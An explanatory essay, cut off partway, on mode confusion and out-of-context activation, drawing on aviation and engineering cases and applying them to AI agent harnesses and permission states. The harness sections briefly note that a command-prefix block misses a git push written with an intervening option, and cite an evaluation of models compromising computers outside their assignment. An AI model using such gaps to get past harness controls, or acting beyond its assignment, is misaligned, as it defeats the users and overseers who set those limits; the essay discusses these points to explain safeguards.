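# Mode confusion and out-of-context activation in deployed AI agents

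## What modes, permission states and mode errors are

A person types a password with caps lock on, and the computer rejects it. The typist pressed the right keys but acted as though the keyboard were in its lowercase state, so retyping the password more carefully does not help.

A *mode* is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. It usually results from *mode confusion*, a mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode its operator thinks it is in. Confusion can last a long time before any error follows. For example, someone who doesn't know that caps lock is on makes no error until they type. *Mode awareness* protects against both confusion and error. It is knowing the current mode, what the system will do next and what will make the mode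 change.

With a keyboard, this mismatch wastes a few seconds. It has also contributed to airliner crashes, and it now arises with AI agents, programs that edit files and run commands on a person's behalf and that ask for approval in some modes but not in others. A related failure, *out-of-context activation*, occurs when a function runs in a setting it was not designed for. This can happen even when everyone knows the current mode. The two failures are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies.

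### From typing errors to automation that changes its own mode

Early text editors had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, and people kept typing in the wrong one. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo. The psychologist Donald Norman took the term "mode error" from such editors and included it in a general account of slips, which are actions people perform without intending to. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 from his own collection, and sorted them by presumed cause.

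Most of Norman's categories cover things that go wrong after a person has decided what to do. For example, a habit takes over and someone who meant to stop at the fish shop drives straight home, or a step drops out of a familiar sequence. Mode errors begin earlier, when the person misclassifies the situation. They then act correctly for the situation they think they are in, so Norman writes that "the fault lies in specification of the situation".

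Some of his examples do not involve machines with modes. One person put a hand up to take off glasses that were not there, and another picked up a ringing office telephone and bellowed "Come in". Norman allowed that habit might explain both cases equally well. People using machines with modes can also act from habit while knowing better, so a mode error does not prove that anyone held a false belief. A follow-up paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, concluded that many properties of existing systems make slips more likely, and that designers can therefore remove some of the causes.

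*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) finds it problematic to call a mode error a slip. A slip is a gap between intention and action, but in a mode error the two seem to match. The operator has lost track of the mode, which determines what the action means. The book cites the flight that crashed near Strasbourg, where the pilot appears to have entered "33" to mean a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the automation was in a mode that read the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute. On this account, a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that interprets the same input in several ways, so blaming only the user leaves the machine's part of the cause in place.

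A text editor does nothing until its user acts, but cockpit automation can control an aircraft from shortly after takeoff through landing on instructions the crew entered earlier. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots who used such automation and extended the idea of mode error to cover it. With older devices, the operator had to do something for an error to occur. With cockpit automation, the crew can also make an error by failing to step in while an unsuitable mode stays active.

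The other novelty is the *uncommanded mode change*, a change that the situation or the system triggers without a direct command from the operator. An autopilot may change mode when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the crew selected some minutes before, or when the system acts to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. Remembering the last button pressed is then no guide to the current mode. This is why Woods and colleagues define mode awareness as an ability to anticipate what automation will do as well as to track it. When anticipation fails, the result is an *automation surprise*: the automation does something its operator did not expect. (Some writers use that phrase more loosely.)

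Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, distinguish three difficulties operators have with modes. An operator may misidentify the current mode, identify it correctly but not understand how the system behaves in it, or understand the current behavior but fail to predict the effect of the next change. Degani et al. also point out that a complex machine is rarely in just one mode. Each subsystem has its own, so the machine's overall state is a list, or vector, with one entry per subsystem. Four subsystems with three modes each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and if a display shows the four entries in four places, the operator has to combine them.

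### The agent, its harness and its permission states

A language model produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, notes that a model can express the intent to use a tool but needs other software to carry it out. That software, the *harness*, surrounds the model, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. An *AI agent* is a language model working in a harness. The model proposes an action, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the loop repeats.

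Some people use "harness" to mean a whole product or the software that runs a benchmark. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes four conditions that a system must meet to count as one: it must have the loop, an interface to tools, some management of what the model reads, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The last condition is the most relevant to permissions.

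The harness changes how a given model behaves, sometimes by a lot. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites one comparison on 50 mobile programming tasks in which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. It also cites preliminary experiments by OpenAI in which a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) could cut a model's tendency to compromise computers outside its assignment more than 100-fold, compared with a research set-up. That figure comes from a single evaluation and isn't a general multiplier, but it means that a description of a model's behavior is incomplete without the set-up in which the model ran.

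A *permission state* is the setting that determines which agent actions run immediately, which need approval and which the harness refuses. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, a research agent with a web browser may search and read freely but must wait for its user before signing in to a site, uploading a file or submitting a form. Permission states are modes in the full sense of the definition, because the same proposed action, such as deleting a folder, runs immediately in one state, waits for a person in another and is refused in a third.

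Limits on an agent come in two forms that can look alike to the person who sets them.

- A *hard control* is a limit that code enforces, whatever the model decides. Example: the harness refuses any command that begins with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository.
- A *soft instruction* is a limit written in words that the model reads and may or may not follow. Example: a line in the project's notes reads "never push code without asking".

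Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, where it says that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. Even a hard control stops only what its code recognises. For example, Anthropic warns that a rule against commands beginning with `git push` misses a push written with an option between the two words. A user who mistakes a soft instruction for a hard control is already in a state of mode confusion, because the user thinks the harness will block an action that it will run.

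### A wrong belief and a wrong setting

A driving incident shows both failures together. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes how Degani, driving on a highway one rainy night, set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, which overrides cruise control without switching it off, and drove at 60 for some ten miles. By then he had forgotten the cruise control, and nothing in the car showed that it was still on. He took an exit ramp that ran downhill, then uphill into a curve and a busy intersection, and lifted his foot to slow down. The cruise control took over again just below 40, and he lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

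Besides the driver's mistake about the mode, there was a second problem. Cruise control, a function for holding a steady speed on the open road, was running on a ramp that ended in a junction. Describing this problem requires three more terms. The *operating domain* of a system is the set of conditions in which its designers meant it to work. An *activation condition* is the test a system applies before it starts, continues or stops a function. *Environment detection* is the inference a system makes about where it is running, such as air or ground, test or production (the live system that real customers use). The cruise control's activation condition was that the driver had engaged it and the car had slowed to the set speed. The condition did not include the type of road, and the system had no environment detection to identify it.

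Mode confusion and out-of-context activation are independent failures. Let *m* be the mode a system is in, *b* the mode someone takes it to be in, *s* the setting, and *D* the operating domain. Mode confusion occurs when *b* ≠ *m*. Out-of-context activation occurs when the function runs while *s* ∉ *D*. The two conditions share no terms, so either failure, both or neither can occur.

| | Setting inside the operating domain | Setting outside the operating domain |
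|---|---|---|
| **Belief about the mode is right** | Normal use: a user switches off an agent's approval prompts inside a disposable, isolated container | Out-of-context activation alone: a user knowingly does the same on a machine that can reach live customer data |
| **Belief about the mode is wrong** | Mode confusion alone: the password typed with caps lock on | Both: the cruise control on the exit ramp |

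The top row has a real counterpart. Anthropic's documentation describes a permission mode that skips approval prompts, with an instruction to use it only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent cannot cause damage. That instruction defines an operating domain. Someone who switches the mode on elsewhere may know which mode it is, in which case a brighter indicator would not help, but a check on the environment would. The caps lock typist needs an indicator, because a check on the environment would find nothing wrong.

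Gertler and colleagues point out that isolation and permissions also fail separately. A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files and networks an agent can reach. An agent inside one may still destroy work there if its permission state allows it, and a cautious approval policy will not contain a process that has already escaped.

### Who can be mistaken

The human supervisor is the obvious candidate, and the driver on the ramp was one. But Andre and Degani modelled the car's controls as a set of states and transitions and found that the design made him rely on his memory when it should not have. The switches were in the same positions whether the cruise control was only switched on or was engaged but overridden by the accelerator. Even a driver who fully understood the mechanism could not have told from the switches whether the car would keep slowing or accelerate again at 40.

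The agent can be mistaken as well. Degani and colleagues allowed for this in 1995, when they wrote that the controller who moves a system from one mode to another may be human or machine. An AI agent is automation to its user, but it is also the operator of the harness, which treats its requests differently in different permission states. The agent counts as mistaken if its output assumes a mode or setting that does not hold, as when it issues a delete command as if the database were a test copy, but the database is live. Calling this a mistake requires no view about machine minds.

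An agent relies largely on text in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at one time, and that text can be lost. When a long session outgrows the window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, instructions given only in conversation may be lost at this step. A user who said "ask me before deleting anything" in the morning could be relying by the afternoon on an instruction the model no longer has. The user and the agent would then both be wrong about which limits are in force, though neither had done anything to change them.

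The third party is the designer who set the activation condition. Long before the event, the designer had to guess the settings in which the condition's test would come out true. That guess can fail in two ways without any component breaking. The test may leave out something that matters. The cruise control's test left out the road, so when the speed fell to 40 on the exit ramp, the condition held and the cruise control did what its designers had specified. Or the test may check the right thing, but environment detection may give it a wrong result.

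## How pilots lose track of what the automation is doing

Pilots can be wrong about an airliner's modes even when every sensor and activation condition works as designed, partly because there are so many modes. Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) put the number at about 25 for a typical airliner, covering thrust, direction and vertical path. In *The integrated mode management interface*, Hutchins uses the term "mode management" for the pilots' job of understanding what each mode does, choosing when to engage and leave it, and anticipating the changes the system makes by itself.

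### From the control panel to the mode display

A flight mode goes through up to four steps, and a crew can lose track of the mode at any of them. Most of the examples below come from the Boeing 737-300, which Sarter and Woods studied in detail in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993).

Confusion can begin when pilots select what the automation should do. They can type a whole route, with its altitudes and speeds, into the flight management computer and then press a button that makes the aircraft follow it. For quicker changes, they use the mode control panel, a row of knobs and buttons below the windshield, to set a single target such as a heading and engage the mode that will capture and hold it. Both methods require pilots to set a target and engage a mode, and it is easy to do only the first. In a simulator, five of six pilots who were new to the aircraft set a target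 without engaging the mode at least once, as did two of 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots address the automation as they would a colleague, who would take a new altitude as a request to go there. The distance between the route keypad and the mode buttons may also contribute.

The same action can also select different modes depending on what the aircraft is doing. On the Airbus A320, at least three actions lead to a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot ignores any altitude limits programmed for the descent. One is selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft is within 200 feet of its previous target altitude and already leveling off. Sarter and Woods believe that the pilot of an A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 did this without realizing how close he was to the previous target. He would then have had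 no reason to expect or look for a new mode. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

The second step, arming, applies only to some modes. An armed mode stays on standby until a condition is met, so the crew has to know the condition. The approach mode, for instance, takes over when the aircraft reaches the radio beams that mark the line to the runway and the path down to it, called the glideslope. Eight of the 20 pilots in the simulator engaged the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude on the panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down.

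The third step is the change of mode, which the pilots often haven't commanded. If a 737 pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system switches to another mode that keeps the airspeed safe. Turbulence can also trigger a mode change. Rosenkrans quotes a 737-700 captain whose aircraft hit another aircraft's wake during a turn in December 2007. The roll mode changed from one that stops the turn at a selected heading to one that doesn't. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course by the time air traffic control intervened.

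Uncommanded changes like these are routine. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that Björklund and colleagues counted 418 mode changes in twelve simulated one-hour flights, and that the automation initiated 171 of them, or about 14 per flight.

The last step is displaying the mode to the pilots. Short text labels at the top of each pilot's main screen, called flight mode annunciations, show the current modes in green and the armed ones in white. On some aircraft, a green box surrounds a new label for a few seconds. A pilot can fail to look at the label, or look and not know what it implies. The label shows the current mode but not why it changed or what will happen next, which the pilot must supply from memory. Sarter and Woods cite the researcher Earl Wiener's list of the questions pilots usually ask about automation, which are what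 it is doing, why it is doing that and what it will do next. They add a fourth question, "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

### What twenty pilots expected the automation to do

Sarter and Woods first gathered pilots' accounts of surprises on real flights and watched other pilots in training. They then designed a simulator scenario to bring up the problems they had found, rather than leaving them to chance. Of the 20 airline pilots who flew it, 14 had flown the 737-300 on regular flights and six were finishing training on it. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor in the other seat. If the researchers could not stage an event, they asked the pilot about it during a quiet part of the flight.

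Few pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more had trouble with unusual events. The clearest case was an aborted takeoff. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort it at 40 knots. The pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle, the part of the automation that controls engine thrust. Up to 64 knots, the autothrottle moves the throttle levers to takeoff thrust and will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. At 64 knots, it changes mode and leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them.

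Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Thirteen of them (65% of all the pilots) did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. The other three could describe its behavior afterwards but had not applied what they knew, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. Four pilots answered correctly, though one of them thought he was just following standard procedure. No one flew the aborted takeoff, so the study doesn't show how many pilots would have lost control of the thrust. A pilot who felt the levers creep forward might well have worked out the reason, but would have had little time to do so at 40 knots on a runway.

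The pilots did no better at predicting the mode display. Only one of the 20 could give the full sequence of labels for the takeoff roll, and only five named the two most important ones. Five knew the height at which the go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing, becomes available.

Another question was how to leave the approach mode once the aircraft was following the radio beams, which a pilot might need to do immediately to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Another seven named at least one method that works and at least one that doesn't, such as pressing the approach button a second time. A pilot in that last group might leave the mode on the first try or lose several seconds pressing a button that has no effect.

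Sarter and Woods also found "some indication" that pilots overestimate their knowledge. Pilots in earlier surveys had reported fewer gaps in their understanding than the simulator revealed, but this evidence is indirect because the surveys and the simulator did not test the same group of people on the same questions. Remarks after the flights also suggest overestimation, among them "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods plausibly explain that pilots get by on a few familiar methods and rarely face situations that would expose a gap, so years of uneventful flying do little to correct it. If pilots do overestimate their knowledge, surveys of them will understate the problem.

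### Where pilots look

These results don't show whether pilots miss mode changes because they don't look at the display or because they don't know what to expect from it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a set of slides from Boeing, describes an experiment to find out. Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens ran it with 20 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. Each pilot flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that recorded eye movements, then took a test on how the automation works.

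The pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the mode labels, according to Sarter's later review. They relied on what she calls raw data, meaning airspeed, altitude and other readings of what the aircraft is actually doing. Their glances at the labels lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for other readings on the same screen.

Three times during the flight, the experimenters displayed a false mode label that made no sense at that point. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at each label, but only one pilot noticed anything wrong, and only once. This result may overstate the problem, because the false labels did not affect how the aircraft flew. A pilot who checked the label against the altitude and speed would have found nothing wrong and could reasonably have carried on.

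A fourth event is better evidence, because the mode was real and had consequences. The pilot was told to change cruising altitude, and entering the change put the aircraft into a mode named VNAV ALT, which holds the present altitude. In that mode, the aircraft will not begin its descent at the planned point unless the pilot takes further action. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the mode label and took no action. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend said they were surprised and could not explain why it happened.

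The time pilots spend looking at the labels varies between studies. Sarter's review includes an experiment on an Airbus A340 simulator in which the pilot flying looked at them 4.7% of the time. In another experiment, with ten two-pilot crews flying approaches, at least one pilot was looking at them for about 12% of the flight. The 12% covers two pilots in a busy phase, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.5% for one pilot over an hour.

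Time spent looking at a mode label is a poor measure, since pilots need to read the label only when it changes. Björklund and colleagues' results are more useful because they show how often pilots looked at the changes. In their twelve flights, the pilot flying looked at 56% of the changes and the other pilot at 65%. Pilots were no more likely to look after the automation had changed the mode than after they had changed it themselves. This is the most worrying result, because a pilot who has just pressed a button at least knows that a change is due.

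Boeing researchers quoted by Rosenkrans give a similar estimate, saying that 30 to 40% of mode changes go undetected even though a green box marks each one. Rosenkrans doesn't give the method behind that range, and "undetected" is not the same measure as "not looked at", since pilots can look at a change without detecting it, as those who stared at VNAV ALT did. It seems safe to say that pilots in simulators miss around a third or more of mode changes. This is not an accident rate, because most missed changes are ones the crew expected and would have approved of.

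### Why looking is not enough

A mode label changes what a pilot does only if the pilot looks at it, takes it in, knows what it means, works out what the aircraft will do next and then acts. An eye tracker records only whether the pilot looked, and Mumaw and Billman describe several ways the later steps can fail.

Pilots can look at a screen without paying attention to it. They daydream during long quiet periods, and they may be thinking through a complicated radio instruction while gazing at an instrument. Conversely, they can notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking directly at it. Expectation also affects what they notice. In one experiment, people who were concentrating on part of a video often failed to see someone in a gorilla costume walk through it. Similarly, a pilot who expects a label to be correct can check a wrong one and miss the error.

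Pilots can also lose track because they don't know how the modes behave. A pilot may read VNAV ALT correctly and still not know that the aircraft will fly past the point where it should descend. Looking more often or making the label brighter wouldn't fix that. Sarter and Woods think poor displays and gaps in knowledge make each other worse. Poor displays give pilots little chance to learn the modes' behavior from experience, and pilots who don't know that behavior can't tell when to look.

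It is much harder for pilots to notice that something is missing from a display than to notice something new. In the 737 study, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal during the final approach, which made its indicator disappear from the screen. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

### Air Inter 148 and the dial with two meanings

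In the crash near Strasbourg mentioned earlier, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, flew into high ground on January 20, 1992. The accident report, which Rosenkrans quotes, attributes the abnormal descent to "an unintentional command on the part of the crew", who believed they had selected a different vertical mode.

On that aircraft, one knob sets either the angle of descent or the vertical speed, and a push-button switches between them. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) explains that the original display showed both as two digits with a minus sign. The crew's "33" would therefore have looked the same in either mode, apart from a small text label. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 820 feet per minute. In vertical-speed mode, "33" produces a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times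 as fast.

The crew had about 47 seconds between the start of the descent and the impact. The captain was probably using a head-up display, a glass panel that shows flight data against the view outside, and this display did not show the mode. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. Two earlier crews had made the same mistake, near Gatwick in 1988 and near San Diego in 1990, and both recovered.

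Johnson and Pritchett recreated the error at MIT with 12 airline pilots. They told the pilots the study was about using a head-up display in poor visibility. An experimenter acted as copilot and entered the settings the pilots called out. On the fourth approach, the pilot asked for a descent angle and the experimenter selected vertical speed instead.

One pilot saw the nose drop, realized at once that the mode was wrong, and asked for a correction. Another took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet, which was soon enough. Six did not take over until about 500 feet above the ground, which was too late to be safe, and four never took over.

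All 12 pilots remarked on the high rate of descent, so they had noticed that something was wrong, but they did not know the cause. Some still believed they were in the angle mode and asked for a shallower angle or for speed brakes. One attributed the steep descent to that mode. Only two pilots noticed the mode labels, after they had already acted.

The experiment probably exaggerates how slow a real crew would be, because none of these pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and they had no real colleague to catch the mistake. But they had not made the selection themselves, so careless button-pressing can't explain the result. The experiment also shows the weakness of relying on raw data. The pilots could see from the readings that the aircraft was descending too fast, but a pilot who thinks the mode is right has to find another explanation for the readings, which takes time.

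### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

A similar failure at sea lasted a day and a half. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. Within about an hour, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, a mode that estimates position from the ship's heading and speed and does not correct for wind or current. The receiver sounded a brief alarm and displayed "DR" in small type, but the position kept updating in its usual format.

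The ship's autopilot steered by that position and could not detect that it was now only an estimate. The officers plotted the ship's progress from the same receiver, so their checks repeated the error. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge would have revealed the error, but the officers did not compare the two. On the evening of June 10, the ship ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. None of the roughly 1,500 people aboard was hurt.

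Pilots who ignore mode labels can usually rely on the aircraft's speed and altitude instead, though the crew of Turkish Airlines 1951 missed even a falling airspeed. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had no such check while they used only one receiver, because the mode they had missed also produced the position they were checking. The Board attributed the accident to the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, and the design of the bridge equipment.

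### Does "loss of mode awareness" explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that terms such as complacency and situation awareness can relabel an event without explaining it. By the same argument, blaming an error on lost mode awareness is circular. Investigators infer from a crew's error that it had lost mode awareness, then use that loss to explain the error. The phrase also places the problem in the pilots' heads when it might be in the control panel.

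Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure such states separately from the performance they are meant to explain. The experiments above support them. Researchers can test a pilot's awareness without waiting for an error by asking which label will come next before it appears. In the 747 study, the researchers recorded where pilots looked, what they did and what they knew, and these didn't always match. Nine pilots saw the mode and did nothing about it. If these states were only another name for error, researchers could not use them to distinguish a pilot who never looked from one who looked but didn't understand, and those two pilots need different help.

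The reply works less well for accidents, because nobody could ask the Air Inter crew which mode they thought they were in. Investigators had to infer this from the flight path and the design of the dial. The MIT experiment makes the inference more credible, since it shows that competent pilots can watch the same descent without identifying the mode. Even so, an accident report that concludes only that "the crew lost mode awareness" omits the useful part, which is what the display showed and why that wasn't enough.

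### What the industry has tried

The simplest remedy is a rule that pilots check the mode display and call out each change aloud. The Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, advised pilots to scan the mode labels deliberately, and not only to confirm a selection they had just made. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends calling out all mode changes. This seems sensible on the A320, where saying "flight path angle, minus 3.3" would make a pilot read the mode along with the number. None of the MIT pilots checked which mode the experimenter had selected, and one of them suggested a spoken check like this, but the experiment did not test it. A call-out also depends on someone seeing the change, and professional crews in Björklund's simulator missed about 40% of mode changes.

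The case for training is stronger because so many failures involve pilots' knowledge of the automation. According to Mumaw's slides, pilots moving to automated cockpits were taught basic operation and left to learn the rest on the job. Boeing proposed to teach why each mode exists and when to use it, so that pilots could reason about situations they had not practiced. Sarter and Woods also want pilots to rehearse unusual situations, because a pilot who can recite a fact may still not use it in flight.

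Experience helps with some things, but it did not remove the larger gaps. In their study, none of the six pilots in training could say what happens after too steep a climb command, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots who could not. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, treat monitoring as making sense of the situation, which implies that training pilots where to look will not be enough. The problem has been studied for decades, but Sarter concluded in 2024 that there were still significant gaps in knowledge about what effective scanning looks like and how to train pilots in it.

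Designers could instead remove modes. Sarter and Woods recommend this, though they admit that airlines ask for different features and that different conditions call for different ways of flying. Boeing presented a design with only seven modes for the whole flight, including taxiing. Its labels, such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", describe what the aircraft does, which directly addresses the problem of pilots reading labels they don't understand. Rosenkrans mentions tests of prototypes but gives no results. The design would also take a long time to have an effect because airliners stay in service for decades, which is why Mumaw argued in 2000 that design changes had to go onto aircraft already in production to affect safety.

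Smaller display changes are easier to install. After the Strasbourg accident, a modification made the A320 display vertical speed as four digits, so that 3,300 feet per minute no longer looks like 3.3 degrees. I expect this to work better than any amount of vigilance, but proving it would require a before-and-after comparison.

Sarter and Woods suggest signaling mode changes by sound or touch, since pilots' eyes are already busy, and showing a history of what the automation has done. They acknowledge that research had barely begun to support such practical advice.

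They are more doubtful about designs that block a wrong action until the pilot corrects it. Such a design works only if the system can identify what the pilot intended, or if each intention has only one correct action. Neither condition holds in a cockpit with at least five ways to change altitude.

In 2006, US regulators amended their rule on flight guidance systems for the first time since 1964, and agreed the text with their European counterparts. Manufacturers now have to consider known sources of confusion, including knobs that feel alike and single switches that set several kinds of target, as the A320's dial did. The accompanying guidance says that when an armed mode becomes active, the display should draw attention to it, for example by boxing or flashing the label for ten seconds. It also recommends audible alerts in some cases where the autopilot is nearing its limits, so that the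 pilot can take over before it disconnects.

The rule on shared switches removes a cause of error, but the ten-second highlight is less convincing. In the flights Björklund studied, pilots looked at only 47% of mode changes within ten seconds, so the highlight would often have disappeared before they looked, unless the flashing caught their attention. Boeing estimated that pilots miss 30 to 40% of mode changes even when the display shows a temporary box. Manufacturers can also use mathematical models of a design's logic to look for confusing mode changes before they build it.

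Accident and incident data can't yet show how much the 2006 rule helped. A joint government and industry group raised concerns about pilot monitoring again in 2013, as Sarter notes, but many of the aircraft flying at the time had been designed under the old rule.

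## How automation stays active outside the setting it was built for

The pilots in those studies had lost track of a mode. Automation can also do harm when nobody has misread a display, because the condition that activates it can be met in a setting its designers did not expect.

### The gap between the condition and the domain

As before, *s* is the setting and *D* is the operating domain. Let *A* be the set of settings in which the activation condition is true. The function runs whenever *s* ∈ *A*, and it runs out of context when

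*s* ∈ *A* \ *D*,

where *A* \ *D* means everything in *A* that is not in *D*. If the designers make *A* a subset of *D*, nothing is left over and the function cannot run out of context. The reverse gap, *D* \ *A*, contains the settings where the function ought to run but doesn't. Designers who narrow *A* too far enlarge that gap, so caution has a cost too.

A system can have settings in *A* \ *D* for years without causing harm. Let *E* be the set of settings it actually encounters. Harm requires a setting in both *E* and *A* \ *D*, so a clean record may mean only that the system has not yet encountered one. It can come to encounter such a setting in at least four ways.

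| Route | What happens | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse in a new system | *E* changes, and the function meets settings that its first system never produced | Ariane 5 |
| Running longer than planned | *s* drifts out of *D* as time passes, and *A* has no time limit | Patriot at Dhahran |
| Dormant code reactivated | The owner has retired the function, so *D* is empty, but a later change makes the condition true again | Knight Capital |
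| Use outside the operating domain | *A* is wider than *D* from the first day, and the user has to stay inside *D* | Tesla Autopilot |

### Reuse: Ariane 5's alignment function

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to a function that had no purpose in flight.

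A rocket's inertial reference system measures its orientation and movement. On one rocket, this system had an alignment function that ran before launch to work out which way was down and which way was north, and its calculations assumed that the rocket was standing still. But a timer kept the function running for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so it continued for about 40 seconds after liftoff.

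Earlier Ariane rockets kept the alignment running so that controllers could halt the countdown in the last few seconds and restart it without repeating a procedure that took 45 minutes or more. The alignment had to continue while the ground equipment took back control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the software would match Ariane 4's.

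Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4 and gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. Once the rocket moves, the alignment function treats the motion as sensor error, and one of its internal values rises with horizontal velocity. About 37 seconds after main-engine ignition, the software tried to convert that value to a 16-bit signed integer, but the value exceeded 32,767, the most such an integer can hold. The timer would have ended the function about ten seconds later.

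Several safeguards could have prevented the loss:

- **Protected conversions.** Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three alone to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that physical limits or a wide margin would keep the values in range. The Board found no evidence that they had used any trajectory data to check this.
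- **A backup unit.** It ran identical software and failed a twentieth of a second before the active one.
- **Error handling.** The specification required the computer to shut down after any such error. That makes sense for a random hardware fault, when a healthy twin can take over, but here both units had the same fault.
- **Full-flight simulations.** In 1992 the project decided to use software models of the inertial units instead of the real ones. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this but concluded that including the real system could have exposed the failure.

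After the shutdown, the active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up under the aerodynamic load.

The Board's first recommendation was to switch the alignment function off at liftoff and to follow the general rule that "no software function should run during flight unless it is needed". The European Space Agency adopted the switch-off, according to its *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996). Protecting the conversion would probably also have saved this flight, but it would have left the function running when its results meant nothing. Switching the function off shrinks *A* to fit *D*, which also removes errors nobody has thought of.

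### Running longer: the Patriot battery at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air defense battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the missile. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, investigated why.

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Army designed the Patriot to operate in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. The Army made it mobile to avoid detection and expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, crews generally kept Patriots in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. One battery at Dhahran ran for over 100 hours.

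Running time mattered because the clock's error accumulated. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using 24-bit registers, which cannot represent one tenth exactly. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick, so after 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was off by about a third of a second.

The radar used this time to predict where a target would appear next, and it searched only a limited area, called the range gate, around that point. The gate's shift is roughly the clock error multiplied by the target's speed. GAO calculated the effect for a Scud:

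| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The flaw mattered little in the original setting. By the same calculation, the clock error after four hours would shift the gate by only about nine meters for an aircraft at Mach 2. In the Gulf, the targets were faster and the system ran for longer.

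No limit on running time required the crew to restart the Patriot system, although a restart took only 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The Army had enough information to set a limit. On February 11, it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Patriot officials said the system would lose a Scud at a 50% shift, and because the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after about 20 hours. The Army never did this calculation because officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for that long.

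On February 21, the Patriot project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but it did not define "very long". The office had released corrected software on February 16, but the software did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack. GAO established why the battery failed to track the Scud, but not whether it would have shot the missile down with an accurate clock.

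### Dormant code: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router made unwanted trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

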